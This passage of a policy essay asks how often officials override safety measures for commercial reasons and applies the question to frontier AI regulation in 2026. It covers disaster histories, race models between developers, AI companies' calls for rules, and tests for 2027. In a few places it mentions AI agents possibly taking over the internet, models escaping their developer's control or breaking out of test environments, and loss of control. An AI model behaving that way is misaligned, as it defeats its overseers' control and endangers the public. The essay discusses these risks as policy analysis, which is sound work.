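| 300 | 60 | 7 | 90% |
| 600 | 120 | 4 | 97% |

A list of disasters would therefore look much the same whether officials overrode three measures in ten or six in ten.

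Some overrides are missing from the list. If a pollutant shortens many lives slightly, nobody may trace the deaths to the officials who dropped a rule against it. The true rate of overrides could therefore be higher or lower than a reader of disaster histories would guess.

### A collection of ignored warnings

Many writers draw on the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first contains 14 case studies, including asbestos, BSE and PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals. The agency asked experts on each hazard to date the first credible scientific warning, describe what regulators did about it, and set out the costs, benefits and lessons. It also asked them to judge officials by the standards of their time, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The delay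 between warning and effective action was usually years or decades, and in some cases more than a century.

These long delays are weak evidence of how governments usually behave, because the agency mostly collected cases in which officials had ignored warnings. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editor chose the second volume's topics with colleagues, an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of scientists who study occupational and environmental disease. These people probably know the failures in their fields better than the successes. Their selection suits a book meant to teach officials what goes wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often governments ignore warnings.

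*Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's first volume, also does not blame economic interests for every failure. It attributes some ignored warnings to decision-makers' short-term economic and political concerns and cites four of the 14 cases, which may be only examples: asbestos, PCBs, pollution of the North American Great Lakes, and sulphur dioxide. In other cases the information never reached the right officials, or nobody did the research. British scientists, for instance, did not begin testing whether cows passed BSE to their calves until 1989, although the agriculture ministry's early position relied on the assumption that they did not. The second volume puts more of the blame on companies, but a company that hides a danger from officials has not caused an override, because the officials had no grounds to act.

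### How many alarms were false?

The agency also looked for precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary. For the first volume it invited industry representatives to send examples, and it found none strong enough to include. The millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, was a candidate for later study, according to edie. Such alarms can be hard to classify. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs and little went wrong, which could mean either that the repairs worked or that the danger was small.

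For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for cases that critics of regulation had called overreactions. (The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it.) They found 88, most of them in a handful of books and articles. They counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their verdicts were as follows:

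| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin, the sweetener |

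Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. But the two lists come from separate searches with different rules, so comparing their lengths cannot show which mistake governments make more often. The small number of false alarms also depends on how one treats doubtful cases. Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) objected to an earlier version of the count, in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), arguing that it labelled risks "real" without evidence of harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Even if that objection is wrong, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5% of the list to 41%, if all 32 unsettled cases were false alarms and regulators had acted on each. Some classifications err the other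 way, by treating real risks as unsettled. Hansen and Tickner call BSE unsettled, for example, although the British government had accepted in 1996 that it was probably killing people.

The definition also excludes the most common complaint about regulation, that officials overreact to real risks. Nuclear accidents and dangerous drugs are real risks, so rules that delayed reactors and medicines too long would not count as false alarms, however many people died because of the delays.

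Responding to a false alarm can also be a reasonable decision. In 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and one died. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 epidemic, which had killed at least 40 million people worldwide, so President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the program after about 40 million vaccinations because they suspected that the vaccine was causing a rare nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner think that even with hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong. Similarly, a disaster does not prove that officials overrode safety, since they may have weighed the evidence sensibly and been unlucky.

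### A random sample of risks

The best way to avoid these problems is to list risks before looking at the outcomes. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) did this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* to find out which of the two regulated more strictly. They gathered every list of risks they could find in English, mostly from academic studies of what people fear. After removing duplicates, they had 2,878 risks, from crime to food additives, and drew 100 at random.

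Two researchers then compared the rules on each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored each comparison +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or the answer was unclear. They worked separately, settled their differences by discussion, and gave less weight to scores they were unsure of. The average over all risks and years was 0.04, too close to zero to show a real difference.

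The changes over time were small too. On 33 risks, neither side was ever stricter, though the researchers found no information on regulation for 12 of these. Europe was stricter throughout on 11 risks and the United States on 9. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14, while the remaining 12 changed in more complicated ways. By 2004 Europe was stricter by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1.

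Earlier researchers had reported a much larger change. David Vogel, who described the California effect, argued that the United States was stricter until the 1980s and that Europe then overtook it. An article in The Regulatory Review calls the change around 1990 "significant" and lists pesticides, ozone-depleting chemicals, car exhaust and new drugs among the areas where America had been stricter. The random sample moved in the same direction but far less, so the famous cases seem to have made a weak trend look strong. A later book by some of the same researchers, summarized by Fabry and Garbasso (2014) in *The Reality of Precaution*, found that each side takes precautions against some risks and not others, and that neither is stricter overall.

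Vogel's examples may still be the better guide to AI. Hammitt and colleagues gave every risk the same weight, so a small recreational hazard counted as much as air pollution. They acknowledged that their method would miss a pattern that appeared only in the biggest risks, which often involve the most money.

The study also provides almost no evidence about economic pressure. If both governments had given way to industry equally, every score would have been zero. The researchers recorded the rules that governments announced, so they would have missed weak enforcement, such as when British slaughterhouses failed to remove spinal cord from carcasses. They did not record when officials first learned of each risk or test why one side was stricter.

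A study of overrides could start from the same list. For each risk in a random sample, researchers would have to date the first credible warning, check whether officials had a workable measure, and search the records for the reasons they dropped it. This would be expensive, since building the list alone took one full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year, and scoring the sample took two more people another year. Nobody seems to have done the larger study.

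### What old technologies suggest about AI

Scholars who draw on history for advice about AI usually pick a few technologies, so they face the same selection problem. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, compares California's SB 1047 with American steamboat laws, the American food and drug laws of 1906, and Britain's "red flag" laws, which once required a person to walk in front of any steam-powered road vehicle.

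The article describes steamboats in the most detail. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed a safety law that July. The law required inspectors to make sure boilers were safe but did not define "safe". Local judges appointed the inspectors and struggled to find people who understood steamboats but had no financial interest in building them. In July 1852 at least 70 people died when the *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson River while racing a competitor. Congress passed a second law 33 days later, with detailed standards for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers, but left enforcement to local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700 people. Six years later Congress created a national inspection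 service, whose work the Coast Guard now does.

From such cases the article concludes that regulation of a new technology succeeds only when it combines technical expertise, central oversight and rules that can adapt. This is a plausible reading of the steamboat laws, but the article deliberately chose laws that failed or did harm. Showing that regulation succeeds only with these features would also require looking for laws that succeeded without them. It is also unclear whether all the chosen laws failed. The article acknowledges in a footnote that the 1838 law might have been a success, since its stated aim was only "better" security for passengers. Settling that would require comparing deaths per journey before and after the law.

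The article mostly blames bad design, but that explanation overlaps with the economic one. The *Sultana* was carrying too many passengers partly because army transport contracts encouraged overloading, and officials let it sail despite known defects. SB 1047 is a closer parallel. An early version covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, even if it had needed less computing. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected. Industry pressure therefore helped widen the exemption for smaller models, which Newsom gave as his main reason for the veto.

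Writers who compare AI to other technologies reach different conclusions. Thierer cites the internet in arguing for restraint in regulation. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI pointed to nuclear power and suggested an international inspection agency for the most capable AI systems. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for existing institutions to adapt. The history of aviation suggests that safety rules and growth can go together, since the American industry itself wanted the federal safety law of 1926, hoping it would reassure passengers.

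Much of this disagreement is about when to act. The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it and change is difficult. Thierer worries more about acting in ignorance, while the European Environment Agency's editors worry more about waiting and advise governments to act once there are reasonable grounds for concern. History has examples that support each side, so an analogy is useful only if the old technology resembles AI in the feature that produced the result. The steamboat laws are relevant to AI auditing, for example, if most people qualified to inspect frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

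### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Commercial interests do not always prevail, as the Montreal Protocol shows. They may usually prevail, but nobody has measured how often officials override safety measures. The closest substitute for such a measurement, Baumgartner's random sample of lobbying issues, is ambiguous because the richer side won only about half the time, but most policies did not change.

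Claims about the conditions under which commerce prevails are easier to test than claims about how often it does, because they require comparing cases instead of counting them. The comparison has to include cases where safety lost. In most of the cases where safety won, a public body already had the power to act. But Britain's agriculture ministry also had that power during the BSE crisis, as did Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima and the FAA between the two 737 MAX crashes. Legal power evidently helps only when officials already want to use it.

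Public attention better distinguishes the cases where business won from those where it lost. Newsom changed his mind about requiring a shutdown capability after the incidents of 2026 had alarmed voters. Mark Smith found that business tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. This is stronger evidence than a few well-chosen cases, because he selected issues by whether business had taken a position, not by whether a disaster followed. But Congress still passed no binding law on frontier models in 2026, despite the public attention.

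Officials have repeatedly overridden safety measures when the measures would have cost an organized industry a lot, the harm was uncertain or slow to appear, and few voters were paying attention. No one can yet say how often they do so even under those conditions. The number of past disasters cannot settle whether a particular AI rule will fail, so anyone who predicts that it will needs to show that the conditions apply to that rule.

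## What advanced AI changes

More money is at stake with advanced AI than with asbestos or beef, and the worst harms are harder to foresee. Both differences make governments more likely to put commercial interests ahead of safety. But many voters are already worried about AI, and some AI companies are asking for rules, which makes this outcome less likely.

### Gains larger than any earlier industry promised

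An official who is willing to trade safety for growth will give up more protection if he expects more growth. Suppose a rule would delay AI's economic benefits by a year. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, an official who expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth would estimate the cost of the delay at $30 billion. An official who expects it to add eight points would estimate the cost at $2.4 trillion, 80 times as much for the same rule and the same risk.

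Investors and developers expect enormous gains. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised a record $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that the companies were on a "$10 trillion mission to create superintelligence".

Forecasts of rapid growth from AI may be wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and predict that its large economic effects will take decades. But officials act on the growth they expect, so an exaggerated forecast can lead them to override a safety rule as easily as an accurate one. Large expected gains therefore make overrides more likely without justifying them. In Jones's model, even growth of 10% a year justifies only a small risk of extinction once people are fairly rich.

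### A state that lives on AI revenue

Governments depend on their citizens partly for tax revenue. In the United States, taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and the corporate income tax brings in about a tenth. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence protects people. A state that relies on taxing wages has a reason to educate its workers and keep their cooperation, and historically this has helped to extend political rights. If AI systems did most of the work, the state would depend on taxing AI profits instead and would have less reason to listen to citizens.

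An imaginary country collects $100 billion a year in taxes, including $85 billion from workers and $5 billion from AI companies. A safety rule that cut AI companies' profits by a tenth would cost the treasury about $0.5 billion. If workers paid $25 billion and AI companies $65 billion, the same rule would cost about $6.5 billion. The finance minister would then oppose the rule even if no company lobbied him.

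*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such a state to countries that live on oil revenue. Resource-rich countries tend to neglect their people, which economists call the "resource curse". Drago expects powerful actors to stop paying for schools, wages and welfare once these no longer bring them any return.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over longer periods, found in 2011 that it generally does not. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions matter more if they are in place before the money arrives.

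*Position* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI, although it exaggerates in claiming that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty. It proposes that governments pass a "token tax" on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. But the tax would also give the treasury a stake in heavy AI use, much as the Asian tobacco monopolies gave their governments a stake in smoking.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, thinks these forecasts leave out the public. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the danger but none that slows it, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organizing. The voters who punished supporters of data centres in November are an example of such resistance. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth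 to influence both governments and public opinion, so resistance in one area could fail because of losses in another.

A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* argued that an AI system able to do every job could also design weapons, so the worst dangers would arrive before the tax base had changed. Dependence on AI revenue is therefore a weak explanation for anything governments do now. That dependence has begun only in small ways, such as the US government's agreed share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from sales to China. If it grows, it will make overrides of safety rules more likely.

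### Laws that arrive late

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The average OSHA standard takes almost eight years to write. AI progress may also be speeding up. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was much of the reason.

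The speed of AI development makes it easier to override a safety rule by delaying it. A company that wanted to escape limits on lead in petrol had to delay them for decades, whereas an AI developer may need only a year or two before a rule describes models that nobody uses any more. Opponents can get most of what a repeal would give them by asking for more study, which sounds reasonable. A rule that is late only because government moved at its usual pace does not count as an override.

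Speed can also help safety. Incidents come more often, so voters have less time to forget the last one. Officials who already have the necessary powers can also act quickly, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June. Speed is a problem mainly when officials need powers that Congress has not yet granted.

### A disaster too large to learn from

Past governments corrected many of their mistakes after a disaster. If each AI disaster had a 10% chance of being too large to recover from, a government that acted after the first one would have a 90% chance of being able to learn from it. Congress needed three steamboat disasters over 27 years before it created a national inspection service. If it needed three AI disasters, the chance of recovering from all of them would be about 73%. The 10% is an assumption, but waiting would be dangerous at any substantial probability.

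Officials who understand that harm from advanced AI could be irreversible might act earlier, and the public already dreads AI more than most technologies. But a danger with no precedent is easy to doubt, and in Britain's beef crisis such doubt did more harm than any wish to protect farmers. In the decline that Kulveit and colleagues fear, people would lose influence gradually, perhaps without a disaster to shock legislators into acting. Irreversibility does not clearly make governments more likely to override safety rules, but it makes an override much harder to correct.

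### Security officials and visible harms

National security officials have usually wanted more of a valuable technology, but some now want limits on AI. They restricted chip exports, pushed for testing after Anthropic announced Mythos, and stopped two of its models. These officials can reach the president as easily as the companies can, an advantage consumer groups rarely had.

Their support is unreliable, however. Other officials believe that security requires America to build the technology first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The June suspension may also have had less to do with danger than it seemed, since the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Security concerns make an override less likely when criminals or foreign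 spies could misuse a model. They help much less when the danger is losing control of AI, because an official who thinks mainly about China can see racing ahead as the safer choice.

Visible harm is a stronger reason to expect more caution. The hacking incidents of 2026 gave campaigners, courts and donors something specific to respond to. In the AI policy blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi mentions that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. The post also quotes a reporter's finding that Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to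 pace AI development. None of this binds developers, but it makes dropping a rule politically harder.

### Developers who ask for rules

Kehoe and DuPont promised to give up their products if somebody proved them harmful. The leading AI developers have gone further by describing the danger themselves and asking for laws. In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a safety standard. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

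Three days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". It proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually an international arrangement that includes China. According to CNA, he feared that a group of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported him, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Trump and the Chinese government both rejected the proposal.

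On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed bodies would test models and could stop a dangerous release. Evaluators would have the same access as employees. The government would block models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities. The most novel proposal would slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule, with an exemption for safety work.

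Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its control over the model's behaviour. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January. He called six weeks a "substantial" sacrifice because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the model's abilities to safety work, and that smaller experiments continued, which will recover part of the lost time. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

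### Why a firm may want a rule that binds its rivals

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known explanation of such requests in 1983. Some American states used to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while shops were closed. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons and still satisfy the bootleggers. Yandle thought many lasting regulations have both kinds of supporter, and DuPont's part in the ozone treaty fits his account.

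Startup founder Brivael Le Pogam has accused Amodei of being a bootlegger, someone who backs regulation for commercial gain. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that only companies with large legal departments could cope with such rules, so the current leaders would write them and shut out newcomers. The state laws partly answer this objection by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million, but a newcomer would still face the rules once it grew large enough to threaten the leaders.

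But a company can want a safety rule without wanting a monopoly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm. When more firms compete, a larger share goes to speed.

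Some invented numbers show why. Two firms compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $300 billion, whichever firm caused it. The risk is 10% if both are careful, 15% if one hurries and 20% if both do. Firms moving at the same speed have equal chances of winning, while a firm that hurries against a careful rival wins 80% of the time. If both are careful, each can expect 0.9 × $50 billion from the prize, minus 0.1 × $300 billion from the risk, which leaves $15 billion. The other results, in billions of dollars for the firm making the choice, are:

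| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 15 | −28 |
| **Firm hurries** | 23 | −20 |

Each firm does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry and each expects to lose $20 billion, although each would gain $15 billion if both were careful. A firm that dropped out while its rival hurried alone would lose even more, because it would still face a 15% risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. In a separate model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms also keep racing when there are enough of them, even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. A firm in this position can warn of disaster and sincerely ask for a law while it keeps building.

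The model also complicates Le Pogam's complaint. If fewer competitors mean a safer race, a rule that shuts out newcomers could both protect the public and enrich the leaders. The model's conclusions depend on the assumption that arriving first is worth an enormous amount. If several companies could share the market profitably, the pressure to cut corners would be weaker. Limits on computing power can backfire, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, because in a market with few firms, richer firms can spend more on both speed and safety.

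Companies might also slow down without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyses two firms that can pause or race at any time while safety research gradually makes more powerful systems safe. Evenly matched firms can agree to pause because each knows that the other would otherwise start racing again, but if their systems are too far beyond what is safe, they race. This restraint requires each firm to see what the other is doing, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies a similar model to the White House accord, notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Evaluators inside the companies could therefore help even without the power to stop anything.

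### Are the requests sincere?

Nobody can observe a chief executive's motives, but a company that sincerely asks for regulation can be expected to do three things that an insincere one would not: support specific laws that bind it, accept some cost before a law forces it to, and ask for the same thing in private as in public.

Anthropic does well on the first of these. In 2025 it supported California's SB 53 while the legislature was still debating it (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*), and Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws (Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*). OpenAI's record is weaker, since it opposed SB 1047 and its president gave $25 million to the fund that campaigned for light regulation. OpenAI's proposed limit on superhuman intelligence would also not restrict the company until its systems came close to the limit.

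The evidence about cost is disputed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when the training run was meant to start and when it will, so no outsider can check the delay. But Anthropic had also mentioned the delay in October in the document that companies file before selling shares. The blog concedes that a false statement there carries legal penalties, so a delay of some kind probably happened.

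Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the company also joined a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that investors did not see the delay as expensive.

The comparison of Anthropic's private and public requests is the least flattering to the company. In June it wrote that without a strong federal law, states should keep full authority to legislate. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices became public. The draft would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states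 free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The company's public position thus moved towards its critics' after they had read the draft.

### How dangerous must a model be?

The most criticized part of the draft is its threshold for blocking a model. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

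Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's relations with the federal government, answered the draft's critics soon after it became public. He said that the threshold came from existing California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He defended the role of the courts because officials could abuse a power to halt models, but he agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses that power. He also said the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and would require a report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gains access to outside systems.

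thezvi, who published Cimino's statement with a response to each point, accepted that the power over internal use was a big improvement. But he objected that the Hugging Face attack would not have met the threshold, although any reasonable person would want developers to report something like it. He also thought that asking a judge first was the wrong order. When a mistake may be impossible to undo, he argued, the government should stop the model and let the company challenge the decision afterwards.

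Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. But according to CNA, the draft prohibits every department except Commerce from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Commerce might therefore have kept the export controls it used in June, but no other department could have stopped a model by itself. Developers can sincerely want a law and still try to make it mild, so their requests make some law more likely but don't make a strict one more likely.

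### What experts expect

One recent survey of experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, supports the view that competition is dangerous. In late 2025 they questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds so that they could revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses:

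| Risk | If governments and companies carry on as now | If they take practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Precautions reduced the estimate for competition by more than half, a larger proportion than for the other three. The experts may think that rules work especially well against a race, but Saeri and colleagues caution that their study design cannot explain the differences. Each expert also had to imagine what "practical" precautions meant. The percentages do not measure the chance of mass death, because they also count catastrophes that cause $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than a million deaths.

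The survey found that experts hold governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for preventing harm, while the public is among the most exposed. This is the division between concentrated and diffuse interests that Olson described, and it gives no reason to expect the responsible parties to act. The survey did not cover whether governments would take the precautions.

### Tests for 2027

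Several decisions in the coming year will show whether AI is following the older pattern. The table compares what people should predict if they expect commercial interests to prevail with what they should predict if they think the events of 2026 have changed the politics.

| Date | Decision | If commercial interests prevail | If the politics have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Deadlines in the White House accord | Companies choose friendly auditors, and the public learns nothing of their findings | All six meet the dates, and at least one audit leads to a visible change |
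| From 1 January 2027 | New York's law takes effect | A federal law or lawsuit blocks it, or the state leaves it unenforced | Developers report incidents within 72 hours, and the state penalizes those that do not |
| Around the turn of the year | Chip provisions in the annual defence bill | Congress drops them or adds broad exceptions | Congress passes them with the main limits intact |
| By about October 2027 | California's proposed standards and shutdown power | Legislators remove the shutdown power or the independent testing, or the governor vetoes them | Both become law |

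The chip provisions include the AI OVERWATCH bill, which would tighten control of chip exports, and the Chip Security bill, which is meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Amodei supports both. They are a demanding test of whether safety rules can prevail over commercial interests, because Nvidia could lose a lot of money. However, the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive has made the company an unusually weak opponent.

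The accord's deadlines are the least demanding test, since hiring an auditor costs these companies almost nothing and both sides should expect most of them to hire one. California's decision will be a more informative test. Legislators will settle the details in the summer of 2027, when voters may have stopped paying attention, and the measures resemble those that business groups helped defeat in 2024 and 2025.

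No single result will settle the dispute. Suppose one side gives California's proposals a 30% chance of passing intact and the other gives them 60%. If they pass, the evidence favours the more hopeful side by only two to one. Four such results would favour it by 16 to 1 if they were independent, but a new disaster or a recession would influence all of them.
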